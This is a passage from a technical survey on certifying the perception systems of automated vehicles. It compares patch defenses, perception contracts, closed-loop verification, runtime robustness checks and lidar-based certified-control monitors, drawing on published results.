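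ObjectSeeker is slow. With only ten lines in each direction and images of 1,280 pixels, it took 771 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor and 117 on eight. Halving the image size cut the time on eight processors to 40 milliseconds, fast enough for one camera at 25 frames per second, and lowered certified recall by less than half a point.

### What should a vehicle do when the alarm sounds?

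ObjectSeeker always returns a list of boxes, whereas DetectorGuard may return only an alarm. For the weak overlap property, this difference is smaller than it seems. DetectorGuard could satisfy the same guarantee as ObjectSeeker by replacing every alarm with boxes of all classes covering the entire image, as Xiang and colleagues point out, but a vehicle could do nothing useful with those boxes.

Xiang and Mittal propose returning control to the driver. If the driver needs five seconds to take over, a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres first, so the software must respond in the meantime. A driverless vehicle has nobody to hand over to. It seems better to use the location of the alarm. The vehicle can treat the place where the unexplained cluster appears in the image as a possible obstacle, slow down and check it with lidar. The geometric detector of Bansal and colleagues would suit this,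 since a printed pattern doesn't change a pedestrian's shape.

An attacker can also set off the alarm deliberately. The guarantee permits an alarm whenever a patch is present, so a poster that triggers one every time could stop traffic on a street. ObjectSeeker keeps boxes from any half image, so a patch that looks like a pedestrian in one half image could cause needless braking. Neither certificate limits how often an attacker can cause these false alarms or detections.

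### Patches on a real road

Researchers usually set the patch size as a fixed share of the image, but a sticker's share grows as the vehicle approaches. With a 1920 × 1080 camera and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 20 cm sticker on a sign covers 5 × 5 pixels at 40 metres and 40 × 40 at 5 metres, which is still less than 0.1% of the image. A patch covering 1% of the image measures 144 × 144 pixels. At 10 metres, that corresponds to a square 1.44 metres wide, which could completely hide a 75 cm sign.

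The certified recall for patches over the object is therefore low partly because the task is often impossible. In KITTI, 44.6% of objects are smaller than 0.6% of the image. A smaller patch wouldn't necessarily help much. On VOC, shrinking DetectorGuard's patch from 32 to 8 pixels raised certified recall for patches over the object by only 2.8 points. This may be because, according to the receptive field formula, even an 8-pixel patch can affect five features in each direction, compared with eight for a 32-pixel patch.

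For a classifier that receives a cropped sign, the relevant share is how much of the sign the patch covers, which is about 7% at every distance. That is more than three times the 2% in the PatchCURE experiments.

An attacker might use several stickers. Xiang and Mittal argue that patches must be near the object, and so near one another, to do much damage, which means one larger patch can represent them. On a sign, however, a square that encloses stickers in opposite corners covers almost the whole sign. ObjectSeeker can combine its masks in pairs, which gave certified recalls of 51.7%, 24.6% and 5.1% against two patches of 0.5% each. These figures come from tests on 200 VOC images at only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of locations, so they don't cover the rest.

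No image defense can recover a sign that someone has covered completely or removed. If an attacker pastes a convincing speed limit sign over a stop sign, the classifier labels the image correctly, but the vehicle still needs to stop. A map that records the stop sign could help, as could a rule to slow down at every junction.

### How certified defenses compare with empirical ones

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested nine empirical and two certified defenses on pedestrian detection. The table shows average precision for people, with YOLOv3 as the detector, under an attack called T-SEA:

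| Defense | Type | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 32.2% | 29.8% |
| SAC | Empirical | 61.9% | 58.5% |
| PAD | Empirical | 86.6% | 80.2% |
| NutNet | Empirical | 87.4% | 84.0% |
| DetectorGuard | Certified | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| ObjectSeeker | Certified | 69.2% | 68.9% |

The best empirical defenses clearly outperform the certified ones in this comparison, probably in part because average precision here requires an IoU of 0.5, whereas the certified defenses guarantee only some overlap or an alarm. Zheng and colleagues also state that ObjectSeeker requires the patch size, but only the certification calculation uses it, not the software that would run in the vehicle.

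The ranking could change when attackers adapt or use an unfamiliar patch. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks bypass SAC easily. PAD remained robust, but it takes about 30 seconds per image. When people wore a type of patch absent from SAC's training data, SAC reached only 4.2% average precision. Retraining it on a wider collection of patches, still without that type, raised this to 71.3%. A developer can't know in advance which patch an attacker will invent, but this doesn't matter for the certified share of objects if the patch stays within the assumed size and number.

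Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches at 3, 6 and 9 metres. The attacks weakened with distance, and the defenses did worst when the camera was within about 30° of facing the patch head-on, which is how a driver normally sees a road sign.

### Does a security guarantee help against accidents?

Mud on a sign, a leaf on the windscreen in front of the camera and a branch across a pedestrian are all patches, so a patch certificate covers them if they are small enough. Unlike the semantic certificates for brightness and blur, it doesn't require a model of what the change looks like. Two of the six variations in Hawkins's stop-sign example, partial obstruction and damage to the sign, are mostly patches. The other four, which include rain and fog, usually affect much more of the image.

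ObjectSeeker also reduces accuracy only slightly. It lost 0.3 points of average precision on KITTI, whereas certified training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10 or more points. A developer with the computing power could therefore justify using ObjectSeeker even if attacks are very rare, as long as false detections stay within their limit.

For accidental obstructions alone, however, Zhao argues that the probability of failure is often more useful to know than the worst case. An object without a certificate may still be detected under almost every splash of mud, so the certified recall of 10.3% on KITTI for patches over the object gives little indication of how often real dirt would hide one. Photographing dirty and partly hidden signs, or pasting random obstructions into road images, would give a better estimate. The case for certification is stronger against deliberate attacks, because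 past driving is a poor guide to how common they will be.

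## Perception contracts: from bounded perception error to a safe control loop

The certificates described so far concern labels and boxes, but the software that brakes and steers a vehicle acts on other quantities, such as the distance to a pedestrian. Suppose that a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, films a pedestrian who is 1.8 metres tall and 50 metres away. The pedestrian's box is 1,000 × 1.8 / 50 = 36 pixels high, and its lower edge is 1,000 × 1.5 / 50 = 30 pixels below the horizon. The vehicle can turn the second formula around to estimate the distance in metres:

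distance = 1,500 / (pixels from the horizon down to the lower edge)

Most of the box certificates for small detectors required an IoU of at least 0.5. A box of the right size still passes if it is 12 pixels too high or too low, since (36 − 12) / (36 + 12) = 0.5. Its lower edge is then 18 or 42 pixels below the horizon, which gives an estimated distance of 83 or 36 metres. If only the lower edge is wrong, the box can pass with an estimated distance anywhere from 23 to 125 metres.

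A vehicle travelling at 80 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 42 metres to stop. Suppose it reacts when the estimated distance to a pedestrian falls to 42 metres. If every box is placed too high in the image by a third of its height, the estimate is always 1.67 times the true distance, so the pedestrian is only 25 metres away when the vehicle reacts. The vehicle hits the pedestrian at 59 km/h, although every box has the certified IoU.

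Even a perfect bounding box can give the wrong distance. If the car's nose dips by 1°, the pedestrian moves up by 17 pixels in the image, and the estimated distance rises from 50 to 120 metres unless the software corrects for the tilt.

### What a perception contract requires

A developer can instead start from the control loop and calculate how much error it tolerates. Suppose the vehicle reacts at an estimated distance of 60 metres and keeps braking once it starts. At ten frames per second, it moves 2.2 metres between frames, so it records at least one frame between 44.2 and 42 metres from the pedestrian. It stops in time if the estimate in that frame is at most 60 metres, so the lower edge may be up to 8.9 pixels too high. An IoU of 0.8 would guarantee this, but a verifier could also check the lower edge directly. The drawback of reacting earlier is that the same error in the other direction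 could make the vehicle brake for a pedestrian 93 metres away.

A perception contract is a bound on perception error, depending on state and environment, that suffices to prove the whole control loop safe. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, give a formal definition. Let x be the state of the vehicle, e the environment (such as the light), h(x, e) the estimate that the perception software produces, and M(x) a set of permitted estimates. M is a contract if it meets two conditions:

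- Conformance: h(x, e) lies in M(x) for every state and environment in the stated ranges.
- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe even if the controller receives an arbitrary value from M(x) at every step.

If both conditions hold, the real vehicle is safe. The first estimate lies in the permitted set, so the next state is safe, and the same argument applies at every later step. Only the conformance condition involves images and the perception network, which makes it much harder to prove. Engineers can prove the correctness condition with methods for ordinary control software.

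### Lane keeping in a simulated car

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, constructed such sets for a simulated electric car on a straight road. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in images of 512 × 256 pixels. Further software turns the markings into two numbers, the car's distance d from the lane centre and its angle ψ to the lane. The controller steers by

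ψ + arctan(Kd / v),

up to a maximum angle, where v is the speed and K a constant. The car starts within 1.2 metres of the centre and 15° of the lane's direction, and must never be more than 2 metres from the centre. To prove this, Hsieh and colleagues require the size of the expression above, calculated from the true d and ψ, never to increase from one step to the next. The construction has four steps:

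1. Divide the car's possible states into cells, for example 30 cm wide and 3° across. Render at least 300 images for each cell, showing roads with two, four and six lanes by day and at dawn.
2. Run LaneNet on the images and fit a linear formula that predicts its estimate from the true values. The formula captures systematic errors, such as a tendency to place the car too far left.
3. Search all the states in the cell for the estimate closest to the prediction that would make the steering expression grow. The permitted set is a ball around the prediction that stops just short of this estimate.
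4. Replace LaneNet by an arbitrary value from the permitted set, and use the program checker CBMC to verify the code of the controller together with a model of the car's motion.

The size of the ball depends on how much error the controller tolerates, so LaneNet's real errors may be larger. Hsieh and colleagues therefore measured how many of its estimates from new images fell inside the ball. With the smallest cells, the share exceeded 90% in several cells but was close to zero in others. The cells with low shares include those in which the car is centred and straight, where the steering expression is almost zero and the slightest perception error can increase it. Hsieh and colleagues consider this gap less of a problem because the car is where it should be. That is plausible, but the proof doesn't cover those states. A requirement that tolerated small deviations near the centre would probably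 allow LaneNet larger errors there.

### Finding the conditions in which a landing is safe

Hsieh and colleagues chose the lighting and roads in advance, whereas DAREPC, an algorithm by Li and colleagues, also searches for conditions in which it can prove the system safe. It starts with a wide range of environments, samples the perception software's estimates and makes the permitted sets just large enough to contain a chosen share of those samples. It then computes every state the aircraft could reach given any estimates from these sets. If some of those states are unsafe, DAREPC splits the range of starting positions, removes environments with large perception errors and tries again. If all the states reachable at some moment are unsafe, it reports a counterexample.

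The main case study is a simulated aircraft landing by camera from 2.3 kilometres away. A network finds marked points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The environment has two parameters, the ambient light's strength and the angle of a spotlight that represents the sun. After 12 rounds, DAREPC had found a set of lighting conditions and permitted estimates for which the landing was provably safe.

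It had removed most conditions with very weak or very strong ambient light. It had also removed a region with normal ambient light and the sun at 14° to 23°, where glare hid the points on the runway. The software worked well with the sun at the same angle but weaker ambient light, because the sunlight made up for the darkness. A developer who tested the two parameters separately could have missed both effects.

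Li and colleagues also applied DAREPC to a drone that flies through gates in fog and darkness. They then simulated flights in randomly chosen conditions:

| Case | Estimates inside the permitted sets | Flights in accepted conditions | Flights in removed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft landing | 92.4% | 30 of 30 safe | 8 of 10 unsafe |
| Drone and gates | 72.4% | 20 of 20 safe | 19 of 20 unsafe |

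The proof requires 100% conformance, and the rates in the second column are lower. Conformance was higher in the 30 simulated landings, at 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates, but an average of 14 estimates per landing still fell outside the permitted sets. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a typical landing. The evidence that the real perception software lands safely is the 30 simulations, which are compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 9.5% of landings being unsafe.

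Stronger evidence would take far more data. Each landing involves about 1,000 estimates, so if fewer than one estimate in a million violates the contract, fewer than one landing in 1,000 contains a violation, even if violations occur in clusters. To show a rate that low, the developer would need three million random samples with no violations, by the formula for certified images in an earlier section. The landing contract came from 40,000 samples, of which about 3,000 were violations. Enlarging the permitted sets would reduce the violations, but if the sets grew too large, the controller could no longer keep the aircraft safe.

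### Using a contract while driving

A contract starts from the true state, which a moving vehicle doesn't know, so an inverse contract starts from the estimate and gives a set of possible true values. If estimates can be up to a third too high, for example, a pedestrian estimated to be 60 metres away may be only 45 metres away.

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a network to output such a set for a real quadcopter that uses a camera to find a landing pad. On test data, the set did not contain the true position less than 0.2% of the time. A controller that accounted for the whole set landed the quadcopter safely, while one that relied on the single estimate did not.

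*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies the idea to simulated cars that follow a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead. A YOLO detector finds that car, and LaneNet finds the lane. Another network, trained on about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states, turns each estimate into a set of possible states. The software picks the riskiest state in the set and passes it to the controller.

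The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. Without the correction, the car left its lane or collided in all 45 scenarios with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these safe and increased driving time by an average of 2.8%. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to the true state falling outside the predicted set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

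The correction's success also depended on the controller. With the same perception software, it made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe for one controller but only 6 of 15 for another. The theorem behind the method also assumes that an action that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in all less risky ones. This is reasonable for the distance to the car ahead but seems doubtful for steering, because if the car might be near either edge of the lane, steering away from one edge moves it towards the other.

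A developer can also design the controller around the error bound from the start. In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) let the bound vary with the vehicle's state, so the controller can choose a route along which the camera gives better information. They tested the method on simulated vehicles and a small wheeled robot. The safety guarantee depends on error bounds calibrated from data, so conformance must again be established empirically.

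### Could local certificates prove conformance?

A local certificate has the right form for part of this job if its property P is that the estimate stays inside M(x), rather than that a label stays the same or the IoU exceeds 0.5. Luo and Liu's joint limit on an aircraft's keypoints is already close to this, since they derived it from a permitted error in position.

The difficulty lies in S(x). To prove conformance for a cell of states, S(x) must contain every image that the camera could record from anywhere in the cell, in every permitted environment. The certified neighbourhoods must then cover all the cells. The camera-motion certificates of Hu and colleagues, which reached ±10 cm forwards, ±5 cm sideways and ±2.5° of sideways rotation, give an idea of the effort. At that spacing, one kilometre of the lane-keeping example would need

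24 sideways positions × 6 angles × 5,000 positions along the road = 720,000 certificates

for a single road in a single light. Even this is optimistic, because those certificates covered one kind of movement at a time, concerned the labels of household objects and required a detailed 3D model of the scene.

*Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, shows what a complete proof without a separate perception contract can look like in a very simple world. Their method divides space into regions from which a drone's simulated camera records the same image. The network therefore gives the same command throughout a region and only has to be run once for it. The software then moves the whole region according to that command, divides the result into new regions and repeats this until the drone reaches its target or hits an obstacle.

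The basic algorithm works in scenes of around 100 triangles. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a corner 50 metres away moves to the next pixel after at most 5 cm of sideways movement. If 100 such corners cross pixel boundaries at different moments, the regions are on average half a millimetre wide. A real street has far more detail, and because of sensor noise, a real camera almost never records the same image twice.

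For real roads, certificates could play a smaller role. A developer who tests conformance on recorded images could certify that the network's output for each image stays within M(x) under sensor noise and exposure changes. Each test would then cover a set of images instead of one. The certificates wouldn't establish conformance in states or weather that the recordings don't include.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

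*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) includes the perception network in the proof, so the network needs no separate conformance test. As in the cGAN benchmark described earlier, a generator replaces the camera, but this proof covers the whole control loop instead of a single estimate.

The case study is an aircraft that must stay on the runway while taxiing at 5 m/s. A perception network estimates its distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple formula sets the steering. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) describes the large simplifications needed to make verification tractable. Katz and colleagues reduced the original 200 × 360 colour images to 8 × 16 greyscale, cutting each image from 216,000 values to 128. They also trained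 a smaller network to imitate the generator and verified the smaller network instead.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies a simulated car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 image, and another sets the brakes 20 times per second. The car starts up to 60 metres from the obstacle, at up to 30 m/s (108 km/h). A grid divides these starting states into 10,000 cells, and a proof for one cell covers every state in it and every image the image generator can produce.

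| Generated images | Verification by | Cells proved safe | Cells refuted | Cells open | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Akinwande and colleagues proved 3,867 more greyscale cells safe than Cai and colleagues had. Bounding the car's possible states forwards in time, step by step, was enough for 2,208 of these, and 551 more required tighter bounds or further splitting. Another 1,105 required working backwards from a collision. The verifier computes the states that the car could reach after some time, then shows that a collision is impossible from any of them in the time that remains. The verifier had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 open colour cells.

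The refuted cells provide limited evidence about perception because in most of them the obstacle is already too close for any controller to avoid. Such cells make up about 32% of the grid. Full braking in this simulation gives a deceleration of 7.93 m/s², so a car at 30 m/s needs 57 metres to stop even without a delay.

The colour result also required a less accurate perception network. Within 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells for a network with a mean distance error of 38 cm, but only 10 for the benchmark's original type of network, whose error was 17 cm. Image size is a further limit, because shrinking a 1080-pixel-high camera image to 32 pixels would leave the pedestrian in the opening example about one pixel tall.

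For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues used a new kind of generator that varies its images through physical quantities such as lighting. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, its images scored 0.82 against simulated camera images, compared with 0.49 for the previous generator. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generated images to a camera. A contract does not establish that the network's error stays inside its assumed set, nor does the generator approach establish this for the camera's images. The network's error is easier to test because one can compare a few numbers with their true values, whereas a real image will almost never match a generated one exactly.

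Both approaches have so far relied mostly on simulation. Habeeb and colleagues cite tests by Fremont and others in which 6.7% of the behaviours that were safe in simulation were unsafe on a real track.

### Control loops without cameras

Closed loops are hard to verify even when the controller knows the true state. Each step starts from the bounds computed for the previous one, so any excess width compounds. If every step made the bounds 5% wider than necessary, they would be about 130 times too wide after 100 steps, which is five seconds at 20 steps per second.

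The ARCH-COMP competition shows the current limits of tools that verify such loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most 12 inputs and about 1,000 neurons, and none receives camera images. No tool could verify a spacecraft docking problem over the full range of starting states.

One benchmark is adaptive cruise control. The network receives five numbers, including the exact distance to the car ahead, and must keep a safe distance for five seconds after that car slows down. All four tools proved that it does in under four seconds, although one modeled the network as reacting continuously instead of ten times per second. A perception contract, which the benchmark doesn't include, could connect this result to a camera. The tools would verify the controller for every distance estimate within the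 permitted error, and the developer would test whether the camera's estimates stay within it.

### Errors that last and objects that disappear

A contract handles lasting errors as long as they stay inside the permitted set, because the correctness proof covers every sequence of permitted estimates, including one that is wrong in the same direction in every frame. The proof therefore doesn't need to assume that errors are independent, an assumption that weakened the crash-rate calculation of Salay and colleagues.

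Outside the set, how long an error lasts matters. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that an analysis of the whole system could disregard occasional wrong classifications, because a vehicle's motion changes smoothly. The braking example shows how a proof could do this. Suppose the contract limits overestimates to 10% and the vehicle still reacts at an estimated 60 metres. Any conforming estimate made at an actual distance of less than 54.5 metres then triggers the brakes. The vehicle records at least five frames between that point and the 42-metre limit, so the proof can tolerate arbitrary errors in any four of them.

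To use such a proof, the developer needs to know how long violations last, but the landing, drone and cruise-control studies report conformance as a share of samples. The 14 violations in an average landing could be 14 isolated estimates or a single run of about three seconds. The developer would have to record complete approaches to many different pedestrians and measure the longest run of violations in each.

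When a detector misses an object, there is no estimate whose error one could bound. Miao and colleagues show a simulated scene in bad weather in which YOLO doesn't detect a vehicle. A contract can cover this case by treating "no object" as a possible output and permitting it only where it does no harm. In the braking example, the detector would be allowed to miss the pedestrian beyond 54.5 metres, but closer than that only in the four tolerated frames. A certificate against lost boxes would be direct evidence for this part of the contract.

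The contract must also limit false detections, since a phantom pedestrian at 10 metres would trigger emergency braking. On busy streets, it must also ensure that the system matches each estimate to the right person. The case studies above avoid these problems because each involves a known target, such as a lane, a runway, a series of gates or one vehicle ahead. A contract for a pedestrian crossing would have to cover a changing number of people, some of whom appear only when they step out from behind a parked car.

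## Checking robustness on each frame while driving

The certificates in earlier sections cover only images a developer recorded in advance. A runtime check would compute a certified radius around the vehicle's current camera frame after each prediction. If the radius were below a threshold ε, the vehicle would not rely on the prediction and would slow down, consult another sensor or stop.

The vehicle has only the recorded frame, but if an attacker changed it by at most ε, the original lies within ε of it. If the certified radius around the recorded frame is at least ε, the network gives the same answer for both. This holds for any frame, including one from a city missing from the test data. The developer therefore no longer has to show that a set of certified images represents the operating domain, which was one of the five inferences from a certificate to a safety claim.

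### Three ways to compute the radius in time

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, put the time budget for perception in an automated vehicle at tens of milliseconds. Most methods take far longer, although the machines in these measurements differ:

| Method | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete verification | Digit classifier with about 100 neurons | 11 s per query |
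| Bound propagation alone | The same | 0.24 s per query |
| Smoothing, 576 noisy copies | ImageNet classifier | 3.8 s per image |
| Smoothing, 60 noisy copies | Segmentation of 1024 × 1024 street scenes | 60 s per image |
| Built-in sensitivity limit | Segmentation of 1024 × 1024 street scenes | 0.1 s per image |

*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed the runtime check and is the source of the first two rows. (Rui Zhang and Jiangchao Liu, who worked on this paper, are not the Zhang of CROWN or the Liu of the YOLO certificates.) One query is enough to compare the radius with a fixed threshold. Branch and bound takes seconds to minutes per image for the small detectors described earlier, which is too slow for the runtime check.

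Smoothing with fewer noisy copies would be faster, but it would also limit the radius. Cohen and colleagues show that even if all n copies receive the same label, the largest radius one can certify with 99.9% confidence is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)).

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of each frame, and the number of copies limits the radius it can certify. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and a 0.1% chance of error, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most 1.5σ, and a radius of 4σ takes on the order of 100,000 copies. The chance of error applies to each frame separately, so at ten frames per second it allows one false certificate every 100 seconds on average.

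*RRISE* (2026) replaces the sampling with a trained estimator of the radius. The estimate is not a guaranteed bound, and small errors matter most near the decision boundary. For example, if the winning label's estimated probability is 55% but its true probability is 50%, the estimated radius is 0.13σ and the true radius is zero.

Networks with a built-in sensitivity limit, described under certified training, avoid both problems and need only one ordinary pass. With a Lipschitz constant of L, the radius is

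R = margin / (c · L),

where the margin is the top score's lead over the next one, and c is √2 for ℓ2 distance and 2 for ℓ∞. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* extends the formula to groups of pixels. Suppose that L = 1 and that the network labels 400 pixels as a pedestrian, each with a lead of 0.05. The radius for one pixel is 0.05/√2 = 0.035. An attacker who wants to relabel half of them must overcome 200 such leads at once, and because ℓ2 distances add as squares, this takes a change of at least √200 × 0.035 = 0.5. The calculation doesn't use the true labels, so it is possible on the road.

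At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, this method certified 81.8% of pixels as correct and stable on the Cityscapes street scenes, compared with 83.1% for a smoothed network that took about 600 times as long. But even a radius of 0.5 is too small to cover ordinary camera noise, which had an ℓ2 size of about 10 in a full frame in the earlier example.

No comparable method exists yet for detectors. According to *LipSSD*, researchers have certified Lipschitz-constrained networks for classification and segmentation but not for object detection. Its constrained detector runs at least as fast as an ordinary one, so speed would not be the obstacle. Extending the approach to the most accurate detectors would be harder. *LipSSD* avoids transformers because limiting the sensitivity of their attention layers is an open problem, and it describes some modules of current YOLO networks as hard to control.

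### A stable answer can be wrong

Suppose the segmentation network labels all 400 pixels of a pedestrian in dark clothing as road, each with a lead of 0.5. Relabelling half of them takes a change of at least 5, which is ten times the radius in the previous example, where the network was right. The certificate is valid even though the vehicle has failed to detect the pedestrian, and any threshold that accepts the correct answer in the previous example also accepts this wrong one.

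Liu and colleagues used bound propagation to compute radii for 100 correctly classified and 100 misclassified images from a digit classifier with 98.6% accuracy. Rejecting images with radii below 0.01 removed 75% of the errors and 3% of the correct answers. At those rates, the share of errors among accepted images would fall from 1.4% to about 0.4%, and roughly three of every four rejected images would have been correctly classified. On CIFAR-10, where their classifier was only 74% accurate, correctly classified images had larger radii on average than natural errors, but their radii were almost indistinguishable from those of images altered by FGSM, a simple one-step attack.

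Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, compared the radius with other scores for detecting errors. They estimated it by searching for the smallest successful attack, so these radii are not certified. On CIFAR-10, they measured how often a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. For an ordinary network, this was 93% for the radius, 91% for ODIN (a score originally designed to detect images unlike the training data) and 90% for the network's own confidence. They also trained networks to have larger radii on images they classify correctly and smaller radii on their mistakes. The next table shows the share of correct answers that each score rejects when its threshold is strict enough to catch 95% of the errors:

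| Network trained by this method | Network's confidence | Estimated radius |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 13.7% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 19.9% | 16.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 47.4% | 53.1% |

The radius did better on CIFAR-10 and worse on the larger and more varied ImageNet, which is probably closer to road scenes. On CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, it did better than the other scores for every kind. That is encouraging for bad weather, but a fixed threshold would probably reject more frames in those conditions, because fog and similar corruptions tend to shrink the certified radius, as described earlier.

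A robustness certificate adds little if the aim is only to detect mistakes. Yan and Weng's fastest estimate processed 825 images per second, almost matching the speed of the confidence score. It separated right from wrong answers nearly as well as estimates that were more accurate but much slower. A certificate is worth computing only where the vehicle needs protection from every change within ε.

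Making a network more robust doesn't reliably make its radius a better predictor of errors. In one of Yan and Weng's experiments, attack-based training multiplied the median radius by 3.7 for correct answers and 2.9 for wrong ones, but the radius separated them no better than before. With the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the same kind of training did improve the separation. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found very little correlation between the certified radius and the confidence of two smoothed classifiers. Some images had a large radius and low confidence, so a developer who uses the radius should probably check confidence as well.

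### What false alarms cost

Zhang and colleagues measured how often several checks reject images that nobody has altered:

| Network and method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet, CIFAR-10, certified radius | 22% | 59% | 86% | 100% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, estimated sensitivity | 29.5% | 74.8% | 92.7% | not reported |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, smoothing | 17% | 36% | 51% | 100% |
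| ResNet-50, ImageNet, estimated sensitivity | 9.0% | 24.6% | 34.4% | 54.8% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, estimated sensitivity | 2.8% | 6.5% | 14.0% | 25.0% |

Only the SortNet row has a full guarantee, because SortNet has a known Lipschitz constant of 1. The smoothing check rejected just 34% of successful attacks at ε = 0.1, probably because it certified the smoothed classifier while the original classifier supplied the answer. The smoothing check's 100% false alarm rate at ε = 1.0 follows from the formula above, since with 512 copies and σ = 0.25 no image can have a radius above about 0.55.

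The remaining rows show results for a new method that estimates the network's sensitivity near the current image from a deliberately altered copy. It rejected at least 97% of the attacks in these tests. Its guarantee applies only when the estimate is high enough, and that depends on the original image. The vehicle doesn't have that image, so it can't tell whether the guarantee applies to a given frame. The faster version of the method also took 0.19 seconds per ImageNet image.

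At ten frames per second, a 22% false alarm rate means about two alarms per second, and even 2.8% means about one every four seconds. Having an automated vehicle fall back on a safe stop after false alarms, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, isn't plausible at these rates. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues call emergency braking on an empty highway clearly unacceptable. They also consider handing over to a human driver problematic, because people who only supervise become less vigilant.

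Acting only after five alarms in a row would remove isolated false alarms, but at 50 km/h the car would travel 7 metres before responding. It wouldn't help when the network has a small radius on the same object in every frame. A milder response, such as checking the region with lidar, would make frequent alarms easier to tolerate (as with the patch alarms in an earlier section). The developer can also reduce the number of alarms through attack-based training, although this usually lowers accuracy too. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, it cut false alarms from 93.6% to 32.2% for one version of the new method.

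### Certified control: evidence about the road

Chow and colleagues, an MIT-led group, proposed a different runtime certificate in 2020. The main driving system must provide evidence that its next action is safe. A small, trusted monitor checks this evidence and blocks the action if the check fails. Finding the evidence may take complex software, including neural networks, but checking it is simple enough that engineers might verify the monitor's code.

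To continue straight ahead, for example, the main system submits a selection of lidar points. Each point is physical evidence that nothing blocked the beam on its way there. The monitor checks that the points lie beyond the stopping distance, span the lane's width and a vehicle's height, include every row of the scan and leave no wide horizontal gaps. A pedestrian whom the network has confidently missed would still block some beams, leaving a gap that the main system couldn't fill with valid points. The sensors sign their data cryptographically, so the main system can't invent points.

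Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car with a 16-row lidar. They dropped confetti in front of the car to imitate snow. The main system filtered out the confetti, and the monitor accepted the remaining points because they were still dense enough. When the researchers made the filter also remove thin plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, the monitor found the gaps and rejected the certificate. The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with more than 2,200 in the main system, and each check took tens of milliseconds.

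With the paper's setting, the monitor can rule out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 metres and at least 90 cm wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph (113 km/h). At 96 metres, it would detect a car but might miss a motorcycle. Assuming the minimum width is proportional to distance, it could rule out a person 50 cm wide only up to about 53 metres. It could also miss a horizontal parking barrier that falls between two rows of the scan, and it can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock.

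Lane markings are harder to check because lidar can't measure what the paint means. In a second test, the main system sent the monitor the camera image and the curves of the two lane lines. The monitor checked that the lines were parallel, the right distance apart and aligned with bright edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several lane errors, which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected some valid situations, such as a faded line or cars hiding the markings at a traffic light. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop. The paper gives no overall rate for missed errors or false alarms.

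Another version used lidar to check that the lines lay on the ground. It correctly rejected a strip of tape placed on a raised platform to imitate sunlight reflected along a concrete barrier. But the monitor had to rely on the main system's estimate of where the ground was.

*Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, a 2021 follow-up by Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, covers whole scenes. The main system groups lidar points into objects. The monitor checks that each group is connected and moves at a consistent velocity, that points fill every cell of a grid in front of the car, that points labelled as ground are at ground height, and that no object is within stopping distance. In a simulation based on the 2018 crash in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, the monitor detected that a crossing bicycle was too close and would have triggered emergency braking.

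These checks don't allow for sensor noise or missing points, and they can fail for a real object at an awkward angle to the lidar, which would cause further false alarms. Signing the data doesn't help if the sensor's own readings are wrong. The results so far come from a model car, recorded drives and simulation, so they are better evidence for the idea than for any particular safety figure.

### Conformal detection: wider boxes for an average guarantee

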